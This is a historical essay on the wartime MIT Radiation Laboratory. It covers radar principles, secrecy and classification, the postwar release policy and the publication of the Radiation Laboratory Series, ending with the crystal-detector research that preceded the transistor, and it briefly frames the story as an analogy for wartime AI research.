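# The MIT Radiation Laboratory, the postwar release of its secret research, and what it suggests about AI research in a war

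## The Radiation Laboratory and its secrecy, 1940 to 1945

The MIT Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, was the main American centre for research on microwave radar during the Second World War. It opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1940, worked in secret for five years and closed on 31 December 1945. Radar finds ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. Microwaves are short radio waves, with wavelengths from about 1 mm to 30 cm, and the Rad Lab worked mainly at 10, 3 and about 1 cm. Between 1947 and 1953, McGraw-Hill published most of the laboratory's technical results as the MIT Radiation Laboratory Series (the Series), which anyone could buy. The Series had 27 technical volumes and an index.

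A war between countries that build AI could push research on the most capable models into similar secrecy. The progress made in secret might then accumulate and be released after the war, as much of the radar work was. The radar case is well documented, so it is useful for studying how such a release works and what its drawbacks are.

### How radar works and why short waves matter

A radar set sends out a short burst of radio waves, called a pulse, and times the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 m in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). The pulse has to go out and come back, so the distance R to the target is half the delay t multiplied by the speed of light c:

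R = ct/2

A delay of one microsecond therefore means a target 150 m away. Wartime sets could time an echo to a thirtieth of a microsecond, according to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of American civilian war research, first published in 1946. That fixes the range to about five yards. The set stops transmitting after each pulse to receive echoes, and a gap of 2,000 microseconds leaves time for echoes from about 300 km away.

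Those echoes are very faint. The wave weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo's strength at the receiver falls with the fourth power of the distance. A target twice as far away gives an echo one sixteenth as strong.

Direction comes from the beam. An antenna, usually a dish, concentrates the pulse much as the reflector in a headlamp concentrates light, and the operator notes where the antenna points when the echo is strongest. A narrow beam gives a sharper bearing. How narrow the beam can be depends on two lengths, the wavelength λ and the width D of the antenna. The beam's width θ, in radians, is roughly

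θ ≈ λ/D

A 1 m dish at a wavelength of 10 cm gives a beam about 0.1 radian, or 6 degrees, wide, which is a kilometre across at a distance of 10 km. The British had a good radar set working at 1.5 m before they moved to microwaves, but the same beam at that wavelength requires an antenna 15 m across, too large for any night fighter to carry. At 3 cm, the 1 m dish's beam narrows to under 2 degrees.

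Baxter also writes that a narrow beam can distinguish two ships that are close together, picks up less clutter from the ground and the waves, and is harder for an enemy to jam.

### The magnetron and the Tizard mission

Radar engineers understood most of this in the 1930s, but they could not generate enough microwave power. The US Army Signal Corps had experimented with microwaves and could not produce enough for a practical set, and the best American tube, the klystron, produced roughly one watt at 10 cm. Meanwhile, several countries were making the same discoveries separately. Baxter writes that by September 1939 the United States, Britain, France and Germany had all made great progress with radar, "working secretly and independently". When British and American officials compared their longer-wave sets in 1940, they found them nearly identical.

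In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a resonant cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that generates powerful microwaves. A magnetic field bends a stream of electrons around the inside of a copper block. As the electrons pass the openings of several hollows in the copper, they set up electrical oscillations inside them, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle produces a note. The size of the hollows determines the wavelength. When Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, tested a magnetron that autumn, it produced about 15 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 cm.

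The magnetron reached America with a mission that Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, led to Washington in the late summer of 1940. The mission had authority to trade Britain's military secrets for American ones. The United States was not yet at war, and its Army and Navy agreed to the exchange expecting to learn little about radar. Tizard's colleagues showed the magnetron to the Microwave Committee, a group of industrial and university scientists under Alfred Loomis, a lawyer who kept a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. A team at Loomis's laboratory had been stuck all summer because it lacked such a tube. Baxter calls the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". The Rad Lab was at work about six weeks after the committee's weekend with the British at Tuxedo Park.

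The committee belonged to the National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt had set up in June 1940 and placed a year later inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush. OSRD paid for most civilian war research in the United States but did little of it directly, relying on contracts with universities and firms. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) count more than 2,500 of these contracts, worth over $536 million. Radar became the largest programme in OSRD's weapons-research branch.

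### What the laboratory did

About 15 physicists met at MIT on 10 November 1940 to start work. Lee DuBridge, the nuclear physicist who directed the laboratory throughout, recalled in the closing volume of the Series, Keith Henney's *Index* (1953), that most of them had never heard of microwaves or of detecting aircraft by radio. The organizers wanted physicists anyway, because industry was already absorbing the radio engineers and hardly any engineer had trained in microwaves. Ernest Lawrence of the University of California recruited builders of cyclotrons, machines that accelerate atomic particles and that, like radar, handle large amounts of high-frequency power.

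On 4 January 1941 a radar set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from the Boston skyline, and in March another, in the nose of a bomber, was detecting aircraft five miles away. The staff had passed 400 by the attack on Pearl Harbor that December. By the end of the war it had grown to just under 4,000, about 1,200 of them scientists and engineers, and they had worked on some 100 models of radar. Baxter's figure of about 150 systems is larger because it includes everything OSRD's radar division paid for. By then industry had produced more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that began at the Rad Lab, with another billion on order. Baxter puts all the radar delivered to the American services up to July 1945 at $3 billion, which would make the Rad Lab's share about half. DuBridge warned against reading too much into that, since many other laboratories and factories were also developing radar.

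DuBridge listed eleven functions of the laboratory and called research "only a small, though vital, part" of its activities. The rest was closer to the work of an engineering firm, with some military work as well. Staff designed components and complete sets, helped factories put them into production, tested them (often in battle), trained the crews, reported complaints from the front, and built small batches by hand when the services could not wait. The two largest divisions developed components, because in 1940 the parts for a microwave radar did not exist. Long-range research always had to compete with the demand for finished equipment. Much of the work at a wavelength of 1 cm went to a sister laboratory at Columbia University, which OSRD's radar organizers deliberately shielded from that demand.

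The knowledge that built up in secret was mostly engineering knowledge. It covered how to make a tube, a switch or a receiver that works at 10 cm, and how to make ten thousand of them. Anyone who uses microwaves can use that knowledge, which is a reason to expect wide use after the war, but a weaker reason to expect new science. OSRD's leaders did not think a war was the time for basic research. James Conant, president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, held that it has to come before a crisis, and Gross and Sampat find that OSRD mostly spent its money accordingly.

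DuBridge thought that possibly no new technology had ever advanced so fast on so wide a front. As the laboratory's director, he was not the best judge of its work, but the dates support his view. The United States had no microwave radar in November 1940. A magnetron was running at 3 cm by the spring of 1941, and sets at 1 cm were going into production when the war ended.

### The wall

The name was a disguise. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later radar laboratory that took over many of the Rad Lab's people and habits, explains in its short history that the founders wanted outsiders to think of nuclear physics, a subject that seemed too immature to affect the war. (The disguise would not have worked five years later.)

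Before starting work for OSRD's research committee, everyone had to be checked by government investigators, take an oath and sign a statement that they had read the Espionage Act. Armed guards stood at the doors. Even so, according to Baxter, employees of the agency and its contractors could have classified information only if their own duties required it. The Army was stricter still in 1940. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, watched the Army test an early radar at manoeuvres that autumn. He recalled in Henney's volume that even generals could not go near the equipment unless they were directly concerned with its operation.

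Classification means restricting information to authorized people on security grounds, and declassification means removing the restriction. In 1941 the US Army had three grades: Secret, Confidential and Restricted. Secret covered material whose disclosure "might endanger national security" or cause serious injury to the nation's interest or prestige, according to the CIA's *Classified Information Protection*. The Army added Top Secret on 15 March 1944 for secrets whose disclosure would do "exceptionally grave damage to the nation", a phrase quoted in the CIA's *Army Regulation 380.5 Establishment of TOP SECRET Classification, Category*. The Office of War Information issued common rules for civilian departments only in September 1942, and these may not have bound the War and Navy Departments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

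Radar fell under the military's secrecy rules. OSRD gave each employee with access to secret or confidential material a copy of the Army or Navy regulations, and Army and Navy officers would later have to agree to any release.

Working with the British made the grades harder to apply, because the same word meant different things in the two countries. From September 1941 the British treated their own Most Secret as equal to the American Secret, their Secret as equal to Confidential, and their Confidential as equal to Restricted. In a June 1942 paper for the War Cabinet Chiefs of Staff Committee, *Classification of Secret Documents*, the Vice Chief of the British Naval Staff complained that this practice had harmed security.

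Baxter judged the civilians' security record "admirable", and Killian (1982) repeated the verdict four decades later in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*. Both had reason to judge it favorably, since Baxter was OSRD's official historian and James Killian had been vice-president of MIT while it housed the laboratory.

### The community behind it

Among those allowed to see the secret research, results spread quickly and far. British physicists invented the magnetron, for example, and Bell Laboratories copied it and delivered the first American ones. Within months, a Rad Lab group working with Raytheon's model shop had a 3 cm version running.

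In June 1941 the Rad Lab sent an early night-fighter radar to England for trials against the British equivalent. The American set had the stronger transmitter and the British set had the better receiver. Engineers combined the two, and the result outperformed both sets. By sharing their work with each other, the two secret programmes got the sort of gain that open science gets from publication.

British scientists joined the staff at MIT, as did researchers from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 1943 the Rad Lab opened a branch in Malvern, on the grounds of Britain's largest radar laboratory, the Telecommunications Research Establishment. Hundreds of manufacturers also had access to the secret work, because they had to understand a device to make parts for it. A firm typically sent engineers to MIT to learn the device and prepare drawings, and representatives of the firm, the laboratory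 and the armed services then met often to settle the design. By 1945 the laboratory's staff included people from 69 academic institutions.

Secrecy kept out fewer capable people than one might suppose, because many of those who might have built on a published radar result were already doing secret war work. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD's research involved 78 percent of America's top physicists, a figure that Gross and Sampat take from the agency's administrative history.

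For security reasons, OSRD's divisions shared with one another only what the work required. A physicist working on submarine detection had no ordinary way of hearing about a new radar receiver, however useful it might have been. The Rad Lab's group on countermeasures (the detection and jamming of enemy radar) moved to Harvard partly because of its security requirements. Secrecy was most extreme for the atomic bomb. After the Army took over the project in May 1943, only three people in OSRD's research committee and its parent agency had clearance for it. Sharing between divisions also did nothing for potential users outside the war effort, such as astronomers, telephone engineers without war contracts, or scientists in neutral countries.

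### Deferred release

Deferred release is what happens when people obtain results in secret, record them, and make them public once the reason for secrecy has passed. For the public to benefit, a result has to get through four steps:

1. **Obtained.** Researchers reach the result in secret.
2. **Recorded.** Someone writes it down fully enough for a stranger to follow.
3. **Released.** The authorities lift the restriction and the record becomes available.
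4. **Used.** People outside the original programme build something with it.

A result can be lost at any of these stages. A laboratory hurrying to equip an air force may never do the work, or may do it and never write it up. A security officer may keep the report secret, or it may come out after other researchers have moved on. The release lag is the time between obtaining a result and publishing it openly, so a finding from the spring of 1941 that was first published in 1947 has a lag of six years. Some of what a laboratory learns is never written down. This tacit knowledge, the skill that reports do not fully convey, moves with the staff, and most of the Rad Lab's staff went back to universities.

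Historians can determine whether a secret result reached the public by tracing a particular device or method from a wartime report to a published volume and then to a postwar product or experiment.

It is much harder to establish whether the public ended up ahead of where peacetime research would have put it, because that requires guessing what would have happened without the war. There was already microwave research in America before the war. MIT had a small group using a 40 cm wavelength to land aircraft blind, and Stanford, Bell, General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA were all developing tubes. Without a war, those groups would presumably have carried on with far less money and no British magnetron, but also with no ban on sharing their work. The physicists whom Lawrence recruited would have stayed with their cyclotrons. Baxter concedes that although war work offered scientists rapid development,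 it was often narrow and usually outside their chosen fields. Whatever they would have found in those fields has to count as a loss.

The two answers can differ. Suppose the 1941 finding passes all four steps and appears in 1947. The public gets it three years late if open research would have reached it in 1944, but eight years early if open research would have taken until 1955. Details about the finding alone can't show which is right. That requires comparing many technologies, which economists have since attempted using records of OSRD's contracts and patents.

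## How the laboratory's results were cleared and published

By the autumn of 1944 the Rad Lab had four years of results, almost all in classified reports or in its staff's memories. Plans to close the laboratory were already under way. Publishing the results would require the government to lift its restrictions and the staff to write up the work for outside readers before returning to their universities.

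### The case for prompt release

In a letter to Vannevar Bush on 17 November 1944, President Roosevelt asked how the government could make the war's contributions to science known to the world as soon as possible without harming military security. He hoped the knowledge would help start new businesses and provide jobs for returning servicemen. Bush passed the question to a committee under Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, whose members included Compton, Conant and Baxter. The committee reported on 9 January 1945, while the war was still going on in Europe and the Pacific. Bush attached its report to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 plan for public support of research. The National Science Foundation, the government agency that grew out of the plan, has reissued it (NSF 2023).

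Stewart's committee thought the country would be safer if it published the results and relied on its own scientists to stay ahead. To the obvious objection that publishing would help future enemies, the committee replied that scientists in other countries would in time rediscover everything the Americans knew. Secrecy might delay them, but it would also slow American research, because most American scientists could not see the results either. Bush made the same argument in his chapter on the subject.

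The parallel radar programmes of the 1930s support the first part of this argument. The second part, which is harder to assess, assumes that the United States would gain more speed from open publication than its rivals would from reading the same books. Neither Bush nor the committee offered evidence for that, although it was a reasonable bet for a country whose laboratories and factories had survived the war intact.

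The committee proposed that, with few exceptions, the government should release information as soon as the enemy could no longer use it in the present war. Under that rule, most of the secrecy would end when the fighting did, regardless of who the next enemy might be. The committee also thought that the government could publish most of the knowledge without disclosing the military equipment that used it. For example, an engineer can learn how to design a microwave receiver without learning what a particular bomber carries.

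Medical research had already set a precedent for publishing wartime results. During OSRD's first year, the Secretaries of War and the Navy decided to withhold medical results only if they were likely to give a military advantage. By January 1945 OSRD's medical researchers had published several hundred journal articles. Radar results, however, stayed secret unless officials had a reason to release them.

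The committee also worried about education. The country had lost several classes of science and engineering students to the war, and Bush estimated the shortfall at about 150,000 bachelor's degrees. The committee wrote that it would be a tragedy to train the returning soldiers "in the light of the knowledge of 1940 rather than 1945". It even wanted the newest techniques taught in the Army's overseas universities, to men waiting for a ship home.

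Two of the committee's practical recommendations later mattered for radar. It wanted the government to lift restrictions on a whole field at once, whichever agency had paid for the work, because several laboratories had often made the same discovery independently and it would be unfair to let one publish while the others could not. It also advised writing up the results during the last months of each contract, when the pressure to produce weapons would have eased but the scientists would still be together and have their records.

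### The executive orders and the Publication Board

President Truman signed Executive Order 9568 on 8 June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered. The order (Truman Library, *Executive Order 9568*, 1945) covers all scientific and technical information that a government agency had developed or paid for and then withheld for military security. Truman gave the job of reviewing it to the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion, who was responsible for returning the economy to peacetime production.

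The Director, a civilian, could require any agency to supply information. Before releasing anything, he had to discuss it with the agency that had classified it. If that agency objected, he could still recommend release to the Secretary of War, the Secretary of the Navy, or both if both had a substantial interest. The Secretaries then decided whether national security permitted the release, and their decision was final.

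The order exempted only what the President declared to be in a "closed field of information", and such a field stayed closed until the President reopened it. The order did not name any closed fields, but the atomic bomb, still secret that June, was the obvious candidate.

Truman also set up a Publication Board to advise the Director, who chaired it. The other members were the Attorney General and the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor. The War and Navy Departments, OSRD and two other agencies could each send a liaison officer to the meetings. The scientists had wanted a different board. Stewart's committee had asked for one inside the National Academy of Sciences, with Army, Navy and civilian members. Bush asked again in July, a month after the order, for a board made up equally of scientists and military men. Truman's board reserved no seats for either group. The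 people who best understood the material could advise but had no veto, which was held outside the board.

Much of the radar work belonged jointly to the United States and Britain. The order therefore allowed the Director to negotiate with allied governments, in consultation with the State Department, so that each country would follow a similar policy.

Eleven weeks later, on 25 August, the government extended the release policy to captured material. In *Executive Order 9604*, Truman (1945) promised "prompt, public, free and general dissemination" of scientific and industrial information taken from the enemy. The order used the same procedure as the earlier one and left the final decision with the same two Secretaries.

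In *The Publication Board* (April 1946), the librarian Ralph Shaw described how the system worked in practice. The main difficulty was the volume of paper, estimated at tens of thousands of tons of uncatalogued reports in boxes and files across America and half the world. Shaw calculated that microfilming just 10,000 tons would take a hundred teams more than fifty years.

The board therefore defined publication modestly, as announcing that a report existed and putting it in a library. Each document was numbered and kept on file until the board, the Army and the Navy jointly decided whether to declassify it. The board's librarians then wrote an entry with a short abstract for a weekly bulletin and sent the document to one of three government libraries in Washington. Readers could order a microfilm or photostat at the cost of making it. Under a separate arrangement, agencies sent spare copies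 of formerly classified publications to libraries around the country. They had distributed more than 400 titles by mid-December 1945.

Much of the material existed only as a manuscript or a single poor microfilm, and Shaw said openly that a large portion might be worthless. The board left it to industrial librarians and their readers to find the useful parts.

Some of the Rad Lab's reports also became public one at a time. A government catalogue lists Report 740, which the laboratory wrote for the Office of Scientific Research and Development and dated 27 June 1945, as "no longer restricted". According to the same entry, the Division of Public Documents had no copies available. An engineer in 1946 could thus be allowed to read a report but have trouble getting a copy. The reports were also written quickly, by specialists for other specialists.

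### What the public learned in August 1945

The government published its general account of radar in mid-August 1945, as the war with Japan was ending. *Radar* (1945), by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, was a pamphlet of about 50 pages that sold for 15 cents. It was evidently finished before the surrender, because it still described the Japanese as the enemy and assured readers that American radar was better.

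The pamphlet was fairly open about principles. It explained pulse timing, the advantage of short waves and the need for the cavity magnetron. It also described the display that draws a map of the surroundings on the face of a tube.

The news magazines reported more of the story within days. TIME's *Science* (1945), published on 20 August, recounted how a British engineer had brought the magnetron to New York in a small black bag and gone to a movie with his American contact to shake off any spies. The article described the tube only in outline and listed the four main parts of a radar set. According to TIME, radar had become an industry worth $2 billion a year, while the entire radio business before the war had been only a sixth of that size.

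By October, even radar countermeasures had an official public account, *Electronics warfare* (1945). The Publication Board's office issued this 38-page booklet by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy.

Nobody could have built a magnetron from TIME's description, but a competent engineer could learn from the accounts that centimetre-wave radar worked and which tube made it possible. The engineer still lacked the design knowledge, such as how to shape the tube and connect it to an antenna without wasting its power, and publishing that knowledge took a much larger effort.

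### Writing the Series

Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the laboratory's research and was one of its associate directors, had the idea for the Series. Robert Buderi's history of radar, *The Invention That Changed the World* (1996), describes his reasons. Rabi believed that basic science had stalled during the war, but that five years of radar research had brought about twenty years' worth of normal progress in areas such as antennas, microwave circuits and the theory of crystals. He feared that once the Rad Lab dispersed, only Bell Telephone Laboratories would still have this knowledge.

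The twenty-year figure was an insider's guess. The fear about Bell was better founded, although other companies and the British laboratories also knew a great deal. The Rad Lab was temporary and its staff would soon scatter, while Bell was a permanent organization with its own engineers and files, owned by a company that would be selling communications equipment after the war.

Louis Ridenour, the physicist who edited the Series, described its production in Henney's index volume. Rabi made his proposal in the fall of 1944, when the war in Europe seemed nearly over. The first outlines covered only basic microwave theory and technique. The planners put the project aside when heavy fighting broke out that winter. Buderi adds that some of the staff confronted Rabi during the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive of December 1944, objecting to writing books while soldiers were dying. According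 to Louis Brown's *A Radar History of World War II* (1999), Rabi went to Los Alamos for a time to escape the criticism.

The laboratory took up the project again in the late spring of 1945. It appointed Ridenour editor-in-chief in May, and work began around 1 June. Progress was slow at first because most of the staff cared more about their technical work than about writing up finished work. After Japan surrendered, Buderi writes, the resistance disappeared, and about 250 people stayed on as editors and authors.

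Arranging publication was harder than starting the writing, because no one had done anything like it before. The Rad Lab worked under a federal contract, so the Government Printing Office had to agree to any publishing arrangement. It concluded that a commercial publisher would be the fastest option. Three publishers made offers, and McGraw-Hill's was the best for the government.

The publishing contract also needed an author. MIT held the government contract for the laboratory, so it had to sign as author of the books. The real authors were hundreds of people about to leave for new jobs, and MIT could not force any of them to finish a chapter. Ridenour wrote that only their good faith guaranteed that the books would be finished, and that the negotiations could easily have collapsed at this point. He credited James Killian of MIT and Curtis Benjamin of McGraw-Hill with saving the negotiations.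 MIT and McGraw-Hill signed on 14 November 1945, less than seven weeks before the laboratory closed.

The laboratory paid for the writing from its own budget until the end of 1945. OSRD then set aside $500,000 to keep the editorial group, called the Office of Publications, running for the first six months of 1946. That was less than a thousandth of the value of OSRD's research contracts. By the start of 1946 most of the outlines were ready and the authors were well into the writing. The plan then was to use about 75 typists, 100 draftsmen and a ton and a half of paper. The editors wrote their own style manual because no suitable one existed.

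Authors who stayed on often had to postpone or give up a fellowship, a professorship or a job in industry. When the Office of Publications closed, many still had proofs to correct and some had substantial sections to write, and they did this work in their spare time without pay. Publication relied heavily on their sense of duty, and a less committed group might well have left several volumes unfinished.

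As the work went on, the editors added books on complete systems, such as *Radar System Engineering*, and on specialized techniques, such as *Computing Mechanisms and Linkages*. The British Air Commission in Washington lent them B. V. Bowden, who obtained British documents, checked that the authors had not overlooked important British work, and wrote some of the text. The Army, the Navy, and most of the important manufacturers already had representatives at the Rad Lab, so the editors could also include the main results from their laboratories.

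Rabi had worried about Bell Laboratories, but its staff also helped with the books that made the knowledge widely available. They read the manuscripts before publication and pointed out mistakes and omissions.

### Security and patent clearance

The armed services had declassified a large amount of technical material by the end of 1945, but every volume still needed formal clearance. According to Ridenour, clearance had two stages. First, an eight-member joint committee of the Army, the Navy and the Army Air Forces went through the outlines with the editors. If an entry looked doubtful, the committee either established that it covered unclassified material or had the editors remove it. When the manuscripts were ready, the committee checked that the authors had kept to the agreed outlines.

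This arrangement kept anyone from spending months on a chapter that an officer would then suppress, and the officers who read the manuscripts already knew what to expect. Ridenour reported very little difficulty. His account does not mention the Publication Board, the civilian body Truman had created to speed up such releases, so the board may have had little to do with the most important release in radar. The services had the final decision under the executive order, and for the Series they dealt with the authors directly.

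Screening the outlines may also have kept some topics from ever being written up for outsiders, whereas a passage cut from a finished manuscript still exists and can be published later. Ridenour did not report how many entries officers removed from the outlines or what they were about, and a reader of the finished books cannot tell where the gaps are.

Ridenour's editors needed a second clearance to protect the government's patents. American patent law at the time favoured whoever had invented something first. If an official book gave the wrong date or credited the wrong person, a challenger could use it against a government patent. OSRD's patent adviser, Captain R. A. Lavender, helped set up the review, and John Batchelor read most of the manuscripts. According to The Scientist's *Detecting Radar's Development*, some inventors' worries about their patent rights stopped the postwar publication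 of Henry Guerlac's history of the laboratory.

Much of the formal clearance came after the Office of Publications had closed, so a few people in OSRD's offices at MIT and in Washington had to complete it.

### Terms, dates and sales

McGraw-Hill paid for typesetting, printing and binding. Because taxpayers had paid for the writing, the contract required the company to pay the usual author's royalties to the US Treasury and let it hold the copyright on each volume for only ten years after publication. A volume published in 1947 would therefore be free for anyone to reprint in 1957.

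The contract had to balance protecting the publisher against keeping the price down. A publisher will not risk money on a long technical book with many diagrams without some protection from copying, but the longer the protection lasts, the longer the publisher can keep the price up. OSRD's general policy, which Irvin Stewart described in his 1948 history of the agency, was to allow copyright only for as long as a publisher reasonably needed to bring out the first edition.

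The first five volumes came out in 1947, and most of the rest in 1948. The dates in this table come from a list on an MIT website.

| Year | Technical volumes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 5 | *Radar System Engineering*, *Theory of Servomechanisms* |
| 1948 | 15 | *Microwave Magnetrons*, *Crystal Rectifiers* |
| 1949 | 4 | *Microwave Antenna Theory and Design* |
| 1950 | 1 | *Threshold Signals* |
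| 1951 | 2 | *Waveguide Handbook*, *Propagation of Short Radio Waves* |

Twenty of the 27 technical volumes were on sale within three years of the laboratory's closing. The last one appeared on 22 March 1951, according to Physics Today's *The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951), and the index followed in 1953. The plan announced in the journal *Nature* in May 1946 was slightly larger, with 29 titles and an index.

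The technical volumes totaled more than 16,000 pages, about 600 each. By the spring of 1951 McGraw-Hill had sold more than 150,000 copies, an average of over 5,500 per volume. The Rad Lab had employed about 1,200 scientists and engineers at its peak, so most of the copies must have gone to people and libraries with no connection to it.

McGraw-Hill had paid the Treasury over $80,000 in royalties by then, roughly 50 cents a copy. The total reached $132,367 by January 1953, a little over a quarter of the $500,000 OSRD had set aside. Ridenour thought royalties might eventually repay the whole direct cost of preparing the books. McGraw-Hill estimated that the arrangement had saved the government about $260,000 compared with issuing the same material as official reports, though the company had an interest in that figure.

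Stewart's committee had wanted the results to be available "especially to young scientists" at the lowest cost consistent with doing the job well. *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* (1948), in Physics Today, reviewed four volumes that cost between $6 and $8 each. At similar prices, a complete set would have cost about $190. That was expensive for a student, though not for a company or a university library, so most young scientists probably read the books in a library.

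McGraw-Hill also sold the books abroad, and according to Stewart's history, OSRD bought about 400 copies of each volume, including 125 for the Library of Congress to exchange with other countries. This was consistent with his committee's argument that rivals would rediscover the results anyway. The American government also stood to gain from foreign readers. Chris Bissell, a historian of control engineering, has called the Series a political statement as well as a technological one, because it presented the United States as the country that would lead science and technology after the war.

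### What the books could and could not do

John R. Pierce reviewed the books for Physics Today. He worked at Bell Laboratories, which had done much of the wartime work and needed the books less than almost anyone. He still called them "mines of information both theoretical and empirical" and said that books on similar subjects rarely reached such a standard. He found material in the volume on klystrons that was not available anywhere else, and a good deal of general interest on microwave circuits in the volume on duplexers, the switches that let one antenna both send and receive.

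Pierce also complained that the books' organization suffered because many authors had written them as an assigned task, to a deadline they then missed. He warned that the books could not be complete or, even though they were new, entirely up to date.

Parts of the Series were obsolete before it was complete. DuBridge described it as an account of radar technology as it stood at the end of the war, but research continued while the authors were writing. The *Waveguide Handbook* came out more than five years after the laboratory closed. When Keith Henney compiled the index in 1953, he left out many entries because, he wrote, "time has negated their importance".

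The delay was longer for results from early in the war. The 3 cm magnetron dated from the spring of 1941, and *Microwave Magnetrons* appeared seven years later, in 1948. Wartime secrecy accounts for more than four of those years, and writing, editing and printing account for most of the rest. Seven years is an upper limit on the release lag, because after the declassification of late 1945 researchers could publish many results elsewhere before the relevant volume was ready.

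The Series was incomplete because of limited space as well as security. The largest part of it deals with components, and DuBridge said the editors had still left out much of the work on them. OSRD's summary reports, such as the National Defense Research Committee's *Radar* (1946), were more detailed, but the services gave them only to authorized readers.

Despite these gaps, the books stayed in use for decades. Brown wrote that for more than a generation almost every electronics engineer and experimental physicist had volumes of the Series on the shelf, and that some people were still using them in the 1990s. Buderi called the Series the "occupational bible" of at least a generation of people working on microwaves. Rabi, whose idea the Series had been, described it as the biggest thing since the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible. Kent Lundberg, who compiled the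 list at MIT, wrote in 2002 that much of the science and engineering still held up after fifty years.

The likely reason is that some material aged faster than the rest. A description of a particular vacuum tube was useful until somebody made a better one, but the theory of how waves travel down a metal pipe, or of how much noise a receiver adds to a faint signal, did not depend on any one device. Rabi's first outlines had concentrated on basic theory and technique, and much of the Series covered them. The services also had less reason to object to general theory than to details of current equipment, so the longer-lasting material was often the easiest to clear.

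Buderi credits the Series with keeping wartime microwave knowledge from becoming the property of a single company. The sales figures make that plausible, since a small firm or a university with no wartime contract could buy for a few dollars what Bell's engineers had learned on the job. But staff who returned to universities could also spread the knowledge by teaching and applying it, with or without the books. Sales and reputation show that a great many people had access to the Series, but they do not distinguish its influence from that of the people who wrote it.

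## Crystal detectors and the transistor

Volume 15 of the Series makes it possible to compare the influence of the books with that of the people. *Crystal Rectifiers* (Torrey and Whitmer, 1948) describes the small silicon and germanium detectors in microwave radar receivers. The transistor, the tiny amplifier and switch inside every modern computer chip, grew out of the same research. But Bell Laboratories had a working transistor in December 1947, before the book came out, so its inventors must have learned what they needed in other ways.

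### Why radar needed a crystal

A radar receiver has to amplify a very faint echo. In 1940 vacuum tubes could not do this well at 3,000 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second), the frequency of a 10 cm wave. Engineers therefore converted the echo to a lower frequency first, a step called mixing. The receiver generates a steady wave of its own at a frequency close to the echo's and feeds both into a device whose current does not rise in simple proportion to the voltage. For small voltages, the current i through such a device is roughly

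i ≈ av + bv²

where v is the voltage and a and b are constants. Suppose v is the sum of the echo, A cos(2πf₁t), and the local wave, B cos(2πf₂t). Squaring the sum multiplies the two waves together, and part of the result is

bAB cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t)

This part oscillates at the difference between the two frequencies, and its strength is proportional to A, the strength of the echo. An echo at 3,000 MHz and a local wave at 2,970 MHz give a signal at 30 MHz, which ordinary tubes could amplify.

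Tubes worked well as mixers up to several hundred megahertz. But at microwave frequencies, the electrons took too long to cross the tube, and the tube added electrical noise that drowned out faint echoes. The Rad Lab also built tubes that amplified 10 cm echoes directly. Torrey and Whitmer wrote that the best of these were about as good as a receiver with a crystal mixer, but that they were difficult to make and never went into mass production.

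The solution was a part that radio engineers had given up in the 1920s. Early radio sets had used a "cat's whisker", a fine wire touching a crystal, as a rectifier, a device that passes current more easily in one direction than the other. In the mid-1930s George Southworth of Bell Laboratories was trying to detect waves about 10 cm long, with little success. *The origins of the pn junction* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) reports that he bought some old cat's-whisker detectors from a second-hand radio shop in Manhattan, and after nearly an hour of adjustment one of them worked. British radar engineers also settled on a tungsten wire touching silicon, and British firms were starting to make these detectors by late 1940.

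### Impurities and doping

Silicon and germanium are semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity better than glass but much worse than copper. Each atom has four outer electrons, and in a pure crystal all four are held in bonds with neighbouring atoms. A phosphorus atom has five, so one is left over and can move through the crystal. Silicon with spare electrons is called n-type. A boron atom has only three, which leaves a gap, or hole, in the bonds. Neighbouring electrons can move into the hole, so the hole moves and behaves like a positive charge. Silicon with holes is called p-type. Adding impurities on purpose is called doping.

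Where a metal wire touches n-type material, a very thin layer under the contact loses its free electrons and becomes a barrier to current. A voltage in one direction narrows the barrier and lets electrons through, while a voltage in the other direction widens it. The contact therefore rectifies, and the resulting curved relation between voltage and current provides the squared term that mixing requires.

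Very small amounts of impurity make a large difference to how a semiconductor conducts. In his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, Bardeen (1956) noted that one part of antimony in ten million greatly changes the resistance of germanium. The first British detectors contained commercial silicon that was only about 98 percent pure, with the impurities spread unevenly. Factory workers had to move the wire around to find a spot that worked, and radar operators carried spare detectors in case one failed.

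### The wartime research network

Frederick Seitz, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, began working on the problem after a call from DuBridge in late 1940 or early 1941. Seitz recalled in *Research on Silicon and Germanium in World War II* (1995) that he was already advising the chemical company Du Pont on white paint pigments. Du Pont's chemists took on silicon as a parallel project. They reacted silicon tetrachloride with zinc vapour to make silicon with only about one part in 100,000 of the impurities that mattered. Researchers could then add a chosen impurity in a known amount. Boron worked especially well, and in 1943 they found that adding about 0.001 percent of it made a detector that was more sensitive and hard to burn out.

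By 1942 the Rad Lab's leaders had accepted that radar would depend on crystals for the foreseeable future. They expanded the programme under Henry Torrey and Marvin Fox, who guided the work of university, industrial and government laboratories. Researchers from these laboratories met under guard about every six weeks to discuss their results, and attendance eventually reached a hundred or more. Seitz thought these meetings were extremely helpful. Manufacturers later produced millions of the detectors.

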